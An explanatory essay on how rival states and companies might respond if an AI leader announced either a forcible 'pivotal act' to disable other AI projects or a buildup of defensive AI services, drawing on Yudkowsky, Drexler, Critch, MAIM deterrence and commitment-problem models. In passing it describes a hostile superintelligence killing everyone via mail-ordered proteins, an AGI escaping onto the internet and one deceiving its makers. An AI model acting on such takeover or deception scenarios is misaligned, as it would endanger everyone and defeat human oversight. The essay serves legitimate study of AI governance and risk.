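# How Rivals Would Respond to Announced Plans for Stabilizing the World with AI

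## Two plans for stabilizing a world with superintelligent AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and several companies are trying to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive work within a decade. It adds that superintelligence may follow soon afterwards, because each generation of AI systems can help engineers build the next.

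Many safety researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting the first superintelligent AI to do what its builders intend. Even if the builders succeed, another developer may produce a second superintelligence a year later, with less care or worse intentions, and one uncontrolled system could be enough to kill or permanently disempower everyone. That danger remains unless someone uses the first system to deal with the later ones.

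There are two main proposals for using superintelligent AI to stabilize the world. One is a single decisive act that stops every other AI project. The other is a steady buildup of AI systems that protect the world against dangerous AI, whoever builds it. Either plan would change the position of every state and company with its own AI program, and any that learned of the plan before it was complete would have time to respond.

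### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made the case for a decisive act in a June 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*. He argues that the ability to build dangerous AI will spread because GPUs, the chips that run AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates, without giving data, that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker actors. In his view, if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.

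Yudkowsky therefore concludes that the leader cannot stop at building a modest, safe system. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is also safe but would not stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. He argues that while only one or a few actors have the technology, they must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

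Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, formally defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry deliberately keeps the term narrow so that people cannot stretch it to cover any useful work that might indirectly help. Curing cancer does not qualify, and neither does proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, since a proof would not change the conditions under which someone might build a dangerous AI. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears, where the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

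Some of the pivotal acts on Arbital's list coerce nobody, such as copying fifty human researchers into computers and running them ten thousand times faster so that they can work on alignment without hurry. Rivals have most reason to fear acts that forcibly shut down other projects, and from here on "pivotal act" means an act of that kind.

The usual example is to "burn all GPUs", in which an AI would design microscopic machines that spread through the open environment, find the world's AI chips and destroy them. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he does not advocate this and offers it only as a mild overestimate of the power an adequate act would need. He chose it partly because he expects the public to find every real candidate unacceptable too.

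Yudkowsky rejects milder alternatives, arguing that there are no weak pivotal acts. If an act requires no superhuman AI, people could carry it out today. They have not managed to, because the actors they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. If the act does require superhuman AI, the system must be able to do things its builders could not have worked out themselves, and a system that capable is no longer safe because of its weakness. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people maintain the properties that make it safe. He grants that projects in between, such as using a language model to improve public debate, would be "cool", but they would not stop anyone.

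The dilemma's claim about what people can do today is more open to question than its other half. Existing armed forces could bomb the world's chip factories. That would not meet Yudkowsky's standard, because the owners could rebuild and better algorithms could make do with older chips, but someone who expected catastrophe within two years might find a ten-year delay well worthwhile. The argument also assumes that the other actors will not agree to stop. If they would, a treaty could achieve the same result without force. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proposed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many people and institutions should bring about the change together.

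MIRI itself has moved towards favoring an international agreement. Its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* announced that since 2023 it had been working for an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI, to last until humanity understands the problem far better. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any country that understood the threat would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for its own survival. A May 2026 blog post (MIRI, 2026) again connects the likelihood of catastrophe with the calls for a prohibition. The best-known source of the pivotal act idea is therefore now working towards a ban instead, and a leader who announced a pivotal act would be taking up an idea that its author never recommended in the form people remember.

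### Defensive AI services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, pictures superintelligence differently. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that it could arrive as a collection of services rather than as one agent with its own aims. AI developers already make products that each perform a task, such as translation or design, and they increasingly use AI to make them. If this went far enough, AI services would together be superintelligent at every task, including developing new services, with no single agent in charge. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

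Section 32 of the report applies the idea to security. It argues that superintelligent-level services can exist before anyone builds a dangerous superintelligent agent, and that people can use those services for defense. Given time and no opposition, it argues, they can make the defenses strong enough to constrain an agent whose goals conflict with human ones. Yudkowsky wants to prevent the second, dangerous superintelligence, whereas Drexler would accept that it may exist in a world that has prepared for it.

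The preparation has four steps:

1. **Design contests.** AI "red teams" devise attacks and "blue teams" devise protections against them, in simulation. The organizers tilt the simulated physics in the attackers' favor and then give the defense far greater resources, so that a successful design has a wide margin of safety. The contests should explore something close to everything that technology could ever make possible.
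2. **Early deployment.** The builders put the resulting defenses in place before the threats appear, with more computing power and equipment than they expect to need.
3. **Surveillance of physical threats.** Operators gather enough information to set a reliable upper limit on what any untrusted actor could physically do. They do not have to know what the actor intends.
4. **Protective measures.** Operators act to forestall threats. Crude measures might mean forceful intervention or strict limits on the physical resources an actor may hold. Drexler presumes that better design would allow milder ones.

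All of this depends on the dangerous agent being outmatched, so it doesn't require solving alignment for that agent. Drexler borrows the term "superpower" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says an AI has one only if its ability in some area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. By this definition, a new AI with enormous abilities would have no superpower in a world whose defenders had comparable abilities and a head start. Drexler also addresses computer intrusion, pointing out that some practical operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security.

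Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree about whether defense can hold. In *AGI Ruin*, a hostile superintelligence orders custom proteins by email, has an unwitting person mix them, and grows from them a microscopic weapon that kills everyone at once. Yudkowsky means this as a lower bound on what such a system could do. Under Drexler's plan, red teams would have found the same route years earlier and defenders would have closed it. But an attacker needs only one route that the contests missed. The plan also works only if the services come first, and nobody controls that timing.

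The last two steps are also the ones a rival state would notice. To limit what every untrusted actor could physically do, the operators would have to see into that state's laboratories and factories. If they also enforced limits on its resources, the rival might struggle to distinguish the outcome from a slow pivotal act. Arbital lists a similar arrangement, a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, as a borderline case.

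Drexler describes the security services as impartial and genuinely defensive, but sets aside the "thorny, path-dependent questions" of what people would perceive, want and do. His argument for strong defenses also assumes "unopposed preparation". These are large assumptions for any plan carried out among rival powers, and Drexler acknowledges that his sketch raises more questions than it can explore. He does consider opposition to the alternative, an AI agent that takes control of the world for humanity's benefit. He writes that its makers would find it hard to avoid provoking "effective, preemptive opposition from powerful actors", whether they acted openly or by stealth.

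Drexler has given rivals a role in his plan since June 2024, in a series of online essays called *AI Prospects*. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, from December 2024, the great powers keep competing for now while their analysts prepare contingency plans. Late in the race, when the risks are clear, they turn together to defensive systems that each side can verify. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of the series, adds the claim that large enough verified defenses would ease the fears that drive arms races. The 2019 sketch permits a leader to announce a defensive buildup alone, but Drexler now recommends a good deal more than that.

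### A leader, a rival and two announcements

Imagine a leader, a state or company that expects to reach superintelligence first and has not reached it yet. Imagine also a rival, a state or company with reason to fear what the leader will do. The leader makes one of two public statements:

- "We will disable all other projects when we are ready."
- "We are building AI defenses and will keep expanding them."

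Everything else is the same in both cases: the size of the lead, each side's weapons and what the rival's spies can find out. The rival cannot be sure whether the leader is sincere. In the first case, the rival knows what is coming but not when. In the second, the leader has named no final step, so the rival must judge when the defenses would also be strong enough to shut down its own program.

The rival has six broad options:

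- **Attack.** It can use sabotage, cyberattack or military force to stop the leader from finishing.
- **Race openly.** It can put more money, chips and people into reaching superintelligence first, or soon enough after the leader to matter.
- **Race in secret.** It can profess restraint and continue its program out of sight.
- **Build arms.** It can add weapons, whether nuclear, conventional or AI-based, so as to remain able to hurt the leader whatever the leader builds.
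- **Join.** It can accept the leader's protection in return for a share of the benefits.
- **Bargain.** It can offer limits on its own program in exchange for inspections, guarantees or a halt on both sides.

A rival government can also combine these responses. It might negotiate in public, add missiles to its arsenal as insurance, and keep a hidden laboratory in case the talks fail. A company has fewer options because it commands no armed forces, though it can ask its own government to act.

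### Terms from international relations

What the rival chooses depends first on how much it stands to lose. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that no combination of others could resist the leader. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as enough military advantage to effectively take over the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reasons that gaining this advantage over a nuclear power would require superintelligence to undermine that power's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues suggest AI might do this by finding and destroying the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a country's missiles, or by making an impenetrable missile defense possible. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. But Rendall and colleagues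 observe that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a state quick to shoot in a crisis.

Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for two different kinds of attack. A state launches a *preventive* attack because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recalls that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had a usable arsenal. A state launches a *preemptive* attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. The textbook case is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. When Drexler warns in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* that a power confident of winning the race might invite a "preemptive strike", he is describing an attack that would mostly be preventive, since the adversary would be acting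 on where the race was heading. The distinction affects timing, because a state may have years to launch a preventive attack but may think it has only hours to launch a preemptive one.

A *security dilemma* exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. It can arise even when neither side wants a war. A perfect missile shield would protect its owner's cities but also let the owner attack others without fear of retaliation. Its neighbors would therefore have good reason to arm. Drexler traces the problem to the offensive potential of systems that governments call defensive, including nuclear deterrence.

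A *commitment problem* arises when a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. The leader might promise to destroy chips and harm no one, or to use its defenses only against rogue AI, but nobody could hold it to either promise once it had a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. In the hardest case, adversaries feel very sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. The paper finds that a credible commitment would then be difficult, though perhaps possible with great policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Where adversaries are less certain, it expects restraint to work better and perhaps to keep their concern below the level at which they would start a preventive war. A leader that announces a pivotal act removes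 much of the doubt about its intentions and so moves closer to the hardest case.

### The available evidence

No one has announced either plan, so there are no rival responses to observe. Predictions rest on arguments like those above, along with formal models, historical parallels and reactions to weaker AI systems.

The models make assumptions explicit, and their results depend on their numerical inputs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and a state pauses once the harm it expects a catastrophe to cause passes a certain threshold. The paper sets the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. That is a reasonable reading of what researchers believe,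 but a head of government who believed the risk was 1 percent, or who feared defeat by the other state more than any accident, might choose differently in the same model.

The historical parallels come mostly from the nuclear age, when governments faced rivals about to acquire a potentially decisive weapon. The parallels are imperfect, partly because a bomb does not help its owner invent the next weapon, while *Superintelligence Strategy* describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. A rival could therefore have more to fear than any government did in the 1940s or 1960s. It would also know less about the threat. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measures of its capabilities are imprecise.

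Reactions to weaker AI are useful evidence because they actually happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The disclosure pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry, so a government changed course because of what an AI system could do, before its developer released it. But Anthropic is an American company, and Washington could summon its executives and regulate its products. A rival in Beijing or Moscow would have no such power over a leading American developer. Anthropic also had not said that it meant to use the model against anyone.

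## What rivals learn from a declared intention to shut them down

When Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, Washington reacted to the capability alone. If a leader declared a pivotal act, its rivals would also judge its intention and its public statement of that intention. Any of these can be present without the others. A leader may have the capability but no plan to use it. A small laboratory may sincerely plan to burn every GPU on Earth but lack the means. A government may keep a real plan secret, or announce one it doesn't mean to carry out, hoping to frighten others into talks.

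Drexler stresses that even enormous abilities bring no "superpower" if others can match them. So a rival that watches the leader's AI do astonishing things must also know how its own systems compare before it can conclude that the leader could shut it down.

A rival can roughly estimate the threat of being shut down by multiplying two guesses: the chance that the leader will become able to do it, and the chance that the leader would do it if able. Suppose the rival puts these at 10 and 20 percent, making the threat 2 percent. An announcement that raises the second guess to 90 percent raises the threat only to 9 percent. If the rival instead gives the leader an 80 percent chance of becoming able, the same announcement raises the threat from 16 percent to 72. But if that rival had already put the leader's willingness at 80 percent, it would learn very little, because the threat would rise only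 from 64 percent to 72. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a declaration matters most to a rival that believes in the leader's ability and has so far thought the leader unlikely to use it.

Rivals also learn from an announcement when to start preparing. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), a paper on preventing any single AI from dominating the world, recommends partly for this reason that researchers disclose the general direction of a project and some of its possible consequences. According to the paper, this would do little harm to the national interest because other countries would gain no technical knowledge, but it would let them prepare a "counterattack force". A leader that announced a pivotal act would give its rivals the same chance to prepare against it.

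### Critch's argument and its weak points

Andrew Critch argued against such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He had repeatedly heard people argue, at least a dozen of them seriously, that the first group to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability or better, should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He counts anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication as force. His examples are hacking into competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with machine-written campaigns to get them shut down legally, and demonstrating such powers before issuing an ultimatum.

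Critch accepts that later projects pose a danger but denies that the leader should therefore stop them. Much of his argument concerns the harm from merely intending to stop them, before anyone acts on that intention or announces it.

He expects a company with this plan to create a winner-takes-all contest. The losers would give up any control over the future, along with the chance to try their own ideas about safety, so everyone would become more desperate. Developers are already racing without a pivotal act. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes competitors who wish, "or claim to wish", to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because others would overtake them. Such a plan would still make losing worse, because it would stop the losers from building another model. After an ordinary commercial race, they can keep their data centers and try again.

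A reader who replied to Critch's follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, thought the laboratory's attitude would hardly matter, because once it had an aligned AGI, it would ask the system what to do and be persuaded to attempt a pivotal act or not, whichever was best. Rivals could foresee this, so they would care only about whether such an act was likely to succeed. That may be true of the final stage, if the AGI is aligned. But rivals have to choose their own policies long before then, and they have no reason to assume that the leader's AI will give advice they would like. The reply is more troubling for a leader that wants to reassure people, because it implies that a promise never to attempt a pivotal act would mean little.

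An unannounced plan can frighten rivals only if they learn of it. Critch expects word to get out through staff turnover, among other channels. A project would struggle to maintain an "us against the world" attitude as its team grew, because people would leave for other institutions and new hires would voice doubts, leading colleagues to suspect them of defecting. A rival government could find out sooner by spying, and *Superintelligence Strategy* puts espionage first among the tactics a state could use to block another's AI monopoly.

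But leaks are unreliable. Critch describes people who said that an AI laboratory should "melt all the chip fabs", the factories that make AI chips, and then denied meaning it when he pressed them. He worried that such jokes would frighten outsiders who did not realize they were exaggerated. A rival that relies on rumor could fear a laboratory that has no such plan, or dismiss one that does. An open declaration removes much of that uncertainty, so Critch's argument applies even without a leak.

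He expects rivals who learn of the plan to fear for their physical safety as well as their property, because an attempt to destroy their hardware could go wrong and injure them. In a follow-up post, he adds that they would also fear the leader destroying the world by mistake, and would hurry to carry out a pivotal act first. Even the head of the company with the plan would have cause to worry, because its developers would be people willing to violate others' boundaries for the greater good, and one of them might walk out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the company.

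None of this follows if the rival doubts that the leader can shut it down. In 2022 doubt was sensible, because a pivotal act as Yudkowsky describes it requires superhuman AI, which nobody had. A laboratory that declared the aim then would have been disliked and perhaps seemed a little ridiculous. But the statement would have stayed on the record, and a rival that ignored it at first might reconsider it after the leader's next model. An early declaration could therefore cause the leader considerable harm later without helping it at the time.

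The step from fear to recklessness has the least support. Critch predicts that frightened companies will take more risks and be less careful about safety, but he gives no example of this happening. A frightened company might instead ask its government for protection or offer to cooperate. Recklessness makes most sense for a rival that thinks it can still win. A rival that is far behind may not catch up by cutting corners on safety, and may see stopping the leader as more promising.

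Drexler expects such opposition. In a single sentence in section 32.7, he lists the difficulties of having one AI agent run the world: nobody could define human values in a way people would generally accept, nobody could build a system people would trust to optimize the world, and a bid for world control, even a stealthy one, would provoke powerful actors. This implies that secrecy would not reliably protect the leader, but he offers no evidence for this and doesn't explain how rivals would detect a stealthy attempt in time. Whether rivals would go as far as attacking depends on what they expect to lose by waiting.

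The leader would be under pressure too. Critch thinks that a team that had hired people for a pivotal act, and now had the technology, would feel it must act before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves. Rivals who knew this would expect to have less time than the leader's published schedule suggests. Both sides would then be afraid, and each would have more reason to hurry as the other sped up.

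### Whether silence would help

Keeping quiet about its intentions may not help a leader, because its capability may become visible anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes tactics, from espionage through covert sabotage to broader hostilities, for states intent on blocking an AI monopoly. Such a state needs evidence that a monopoly is coming, and it can get that from the leader's data centers and the performance of its models. Cautious governments also tend to plan for what other states could do to them, whatever those states say they intend. As the leader's abilities grow, a rival may come to think the leader is more willing to act against it, even without an announcement.

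Silence still has some value while the rival is unsure, because a leader that has declared a pivotal act must persuade people that it has changed its mind before it can try to show restraint. But this advantage belongs mainly to a leader without a secret plan. If such a plan leaks, the rival learns about the intention and the deception together, and will probably discount whatever the leader says next.

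Rob Bensinger of MIRI described another danger of silence in a reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He thinks humanity will very likely need a pivotal act, and that disaster becomes more likely if people cannot discuss one candidly and then rush into it at the last minute. He argues that even someone who sees a 10 percent chance of needing one should want to reduce the stigma around the subject. Another reader countered that if many people in AI safety advocate a pivotal act, the decision makers they hope to influence will trust them less.

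Both points have some merit because they concern different activities. Researchers can study pivotal acts in public without any laboratory adopting one, much as academics study nuclear first strikes. But AI safety researchers and AI developers often know each other and sometimes move between the two fields, so a foreign intelligence service reading their discussions would have to guess which ideas someone planned to carry out.

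### Who should hold the means to stop AI

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch supports humanity developing ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, because disabling hardware does less damage than explosives. Humanity might use them against an AGI that had escaped onto the internet, or against an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. But he opposes having the teams that develop AGI plan to build these weapons, because of the racing and fear that would cause. He also doubts that anyone should let an AGI direct such an intervention, since it might be deceiving its makers.

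The distinction would reassure a competing company more than a competing state. A company could reasonably prefer that a lawful authority, rather than its main commercial rival, had the power to shut it down. The government of a nation that others considered irresponsible would still be a target under Idea A, and would want to know who decides which nations are irresponsible.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published in June, Critch took up the question of who acts. He proposes a shared effort, which he calls a pivotal process, and gives the example of an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment apparently running rogue AI. The network would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the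 emitters in their own jurisdictions.

He prefers the process for two main reasons. It can proceed piece by piece, so the whole world doesn't change at once, and it doesn't keep signaling to others that one group is about to remake the world on its own. He admits that the process requires solving many coordination problems, and he does not predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch had only made the frightening parts vague. He asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" operating the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He wrote that he had used "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how scary such things are. Another reader, who described a career working on hardware and software systems, wrote that, as far as he could tell, a non-nuclear pulse emitter would in practice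 be something like a missile with a small explosion at the end. He asked whether a network based in the United States would fire across the border if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. The detector would also fire at innocent targets or miss real ones, depending on how quickly it raised the alarm.

A state that helps design the network, controls the emitters on its own soil and can veto their use has much less to fear from it than from a foreign company's secret weapon, so these replies don't show that a shared process is as provocative as a unilateral act. But they do show that sharing helps only the states that take part, since a pivotal process could look to the others like a pivotal act by a coalition.

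Bensinger objected on grounds of speed. He expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones even without outside approval, and thinks that each additional institution that must agree makes them more likely to finish too late or cut corners. He guessed that if the future is saved, there is a roughly 2 to 5 percent chance that a pivotal process will be how it happens. A reader who disagreed with him gave a similar range for acts planned as pivotal. There is nothing to check either guess against, so they mainly reflect how differently the two men picture the arrival of AGI. Bensinger expects a sudden, hugely powerful invention, while his critic puts more hope in gradual steering by many people.

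Others questioned whether anyone had to shut down other projects at all. One respondent to *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* suggested that a safe leading AI could make the world more resilient, for example by deploying vaccines against new viruses. It could also deter attacks by threatening to shut down only those AIs that tried to harm many people, and help rivals reach compromises. This resembles Drexler's defensive plan but adds a threat. The respondent later conceded a major limitation: safety takes time and money, so a less careful project might overtake the safe one.

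A joint international project would be a more formal kind of pivotal process. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers one as a way for countries to leave a future agreement limiting AI development. With one project instead of several competitors, the members could decide together how to balance progress and safety, and restrict the work when they chose. The paper acknowledges that this might need unprecedented coordination between states, and that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single member. The members would then have some of the same worries about the project that they had about each other.

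### Whether outsiders can be persuaded in time

The sharpest reply to Critch came from a critic who said that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. He said that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which most organizations are not worried about extinction. In his view, telling these people that shutdown is the United Nations' job is no use if they can't convince the United Nations to care. He thought this was the two camps' biggest disagreement, though he agreed with Critch about the dangers of advocating aggressive unilateral action.

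Critch had predicted that before a company reached AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to neutral, influential people who had not believed them possible. Those people could then help bring in regulation. The Mythos episode fits this prediction quite well within one country, but it is much weaker evidence that a demonstration would lead rival governments to agree on a worldwide shutdown.

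MIRI had been on the pessimistic side of this dispute but changed its position. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, admits that until recently the organization had "much more hope" in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, because the difficulties of enforcing one seemed too obvious. MIRI changed its mind because it lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected.

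Most of the evidence for that receptiveness comes from 2023. *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

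All this shows that people in power were willing to listen, but not that they would agree to stop. Bourgon thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, though every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, saying she expected more from influencing decision makers in the laboratories than from substantial regulation over the following one to three years. MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* confirmed that public communication and policy change were now the organization's top priorities, and described it as more hopeful about intergovernmental agreements only "relatively speaking".

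If governments won't agree to a moratorium yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of its technical governance team, develop the proposal in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, arguing that even people who see no need for a halt now should want humanity to be able to call one. This is close to Critch's Idea A, with monitoring and controls on chips in place of pulse weapons. MIRI has come to share something like his view of who should stop dangerous AI development, although it remains far more pessimistic than he was about what will happen if nobody does.

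### Whether anyone has avowed the aim

Critch wrote in 2022 that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. He also wrote, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that no successful laboratory was aiming at one, "at least not all on their own". No laboratory or government appears to have publicly adopted that aim since.

The closest match is a national policy proposal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a "US National Project", in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in this scenario and low in one where countries build an off switch and then halt development. These ratings are their own judgments, and their organization campaigns for the halt.

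The paper bases its scenario on writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It cautions that earlier accounts of such scenarios are often vague and that it may have misrepresented other people's positions. Analysts in Beijing would have the same trouble interpreting these texts. They would have to decide whether an essay by the head of a leading AI company was his own opinion or an early version of American policy, and they could not safely assume the former.

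## When a rival would attack before the plan is complete

A rival that takes the leader's plan seriously must still decide whether attacking is better than waiting. War harms even the side that wins, so fear alone is not a good reason for a government to start one. Political scientists usually explain preventive attacks as the result of a commitment problem.

### Why a promise is not enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why reasonable governments fight when war destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement both would prefer. Sometimes they misjudge each other, because each knows its own strength better than the other does and has reason to exaggerate it. But even governments that agree about who would win can fight if one of them is growing stronger. The declining state could get good terms today, but it knows that the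 rising state, whatever it promises now, will be able to dictate new ones later.

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war share this structure and all involve a large, rapid shift in power. Speed matters because a state in slow decline can wait a year and still fight on almost the same terms, and the rising state can make up for that small loss with a concession each year. If the whole shift comes at once, the rising state may be unable to offer enough today to make up for what the declining state is about to lose.

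A pivotal act would be an extremely large and rapid shift in power. Drexler's defenses would arrive piece by piece, which should make them easier for a rival to accept, although enough of them could leave the rival as weak as a pivotal act would.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader and the rival are competing over something worth 1 in total, and each now holds half. If the rival attacks, it keeps its 0.5 but suffers losses of 0.2 from the fighting, so attacking is worth 0.3 to it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

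The rival expects to be left with 0.05 if the leader completes a pivotal act, so it attacks. If the war also costs the leader 0.2, each side ends up with 0.3, and both would have done better with any peaceful split that gave the rival between 0.3 and 0.7. The leader would promise the rival 0.4 to hold off, but after the pivotal act it could give the rival 0.05 and keep the rest.

Suppose the leader announces a defense that, if genuine, would leave the rival with 0.35. The rival would lose some influence but still have more than the 0.3 it would get from a war, so it would wait if it were sure the defense was genuine. But the "defense" may really be a bid for control that would leave the rival with 0.05. If the rival gives this a probability *p*, waiting is worth 0.35 − 0.30*p*, which is less than 0.3 once *p* exceeds one in six. The rival would therefore attack if it were less than five-sixths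 sure that the leader was honest.

The example leaves out the chance that the attack fails. Suppose the rival loses 0.2 by attacking, whether or not the attack succeeds, and a failed attack has no other effect. The rival should attack only if the chance of success, multiplied by what success would save, is greater than 0.2. Success against a pivotal act saves 0.45, so the chance of success must be above about 44 percent.

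| Chance that the attack works | If the leader announces a pivotal act | If the leader announces a defense |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Attack | Attack if a bid for control is more than 17% likely |
| 80% | Attack | Attack if it is more than 33% likely |
| 60% | Attack | Attack if it is more than 61% likely |
| 40% | Wait | Wait, even if a bid for control is certain |

The model also leaves out retaliation, which would raise the rival's cost of attacking. Even if an attack were sure to work, that cost would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.45 before the rival preferred to live with a pivotal act. At 0.3, it would tolerate an announced defense unless it thought a bid for control was more likely than not. A nuclear war would cost far more than either figure, so the rival's decision depends heavily on how the leader would respond to an attack on its data centers.

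Finally, the leader could give the rival something in exchange for waiting. A rival that expects a pivotal act would need something worth 0.25 that the leader could not take back afterwards. Money and territory would be poor choices, because a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could recover both. A rival that saw a one-in-three chance of a bid for control would need only 0.05.

### Sabotage instead of war

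A rival may be able to stop the leader without a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, centers on this possibility. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can strike without being destroyed in return.

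The argument is that a rival has reason to disable the leader's superintelligence project before it is complete, because the project threatens the rival's survival whether or not the leader keeps control of the AI. If the leader loses control, the AI may kill everyone, including the rival's population. If the leader keeps control, the rival is at the leader's mercy. The rival would probably start with quiet interference and move to open attacks only if that failed. A leader that foresaw this would not attempt the project.

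Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, broke the argument into three premises and gave each a probability. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, casts the United States as leader and China as rival:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
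3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (60 percent).

Together these give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. The chance that China would attack depends only on the first two, which multiply to 42 percent. That leaves about 17 percent for the most dangerous case, in which China attacks and the United States carries on. "Attack" here covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons, and Delaney thinks the severe options are much less likely than the mild ones.

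These are one researcher's judgments about a leader that has not said it will shut anyone down. An announced pivotal act would probably change all three judgments. Delaney doubts the first premise partly because the Chinese establishment may find it hard to take speculation about decisive advantages seriously, and a declaration from Washington would make that easier. He also finds it difficult to imagine any American promise, made before such an advantage, that would still bind afterwards. If the United States declared a pivotal act, it would not be offering a reassuring promise at all. A president who had publicly committed to the plan might also find it harder to back down. Together, these changes would make an attack more likely and a settlement less likely.

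### Could a rival know when to act?

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that AI lacks what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI development advances a little at a time, and whoever is ahead could keep each step too small to justify a response. Rivals might also fail to notice the work or to judge how dangerous it is.

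RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) thought this uncertainty would make the regime dangerous as well as unreliable. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that there is a usable red line, which they call an intelligence recursion. In it, AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy, and each generation designs the next. They cite projections that this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested them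 by taking down the power grid.

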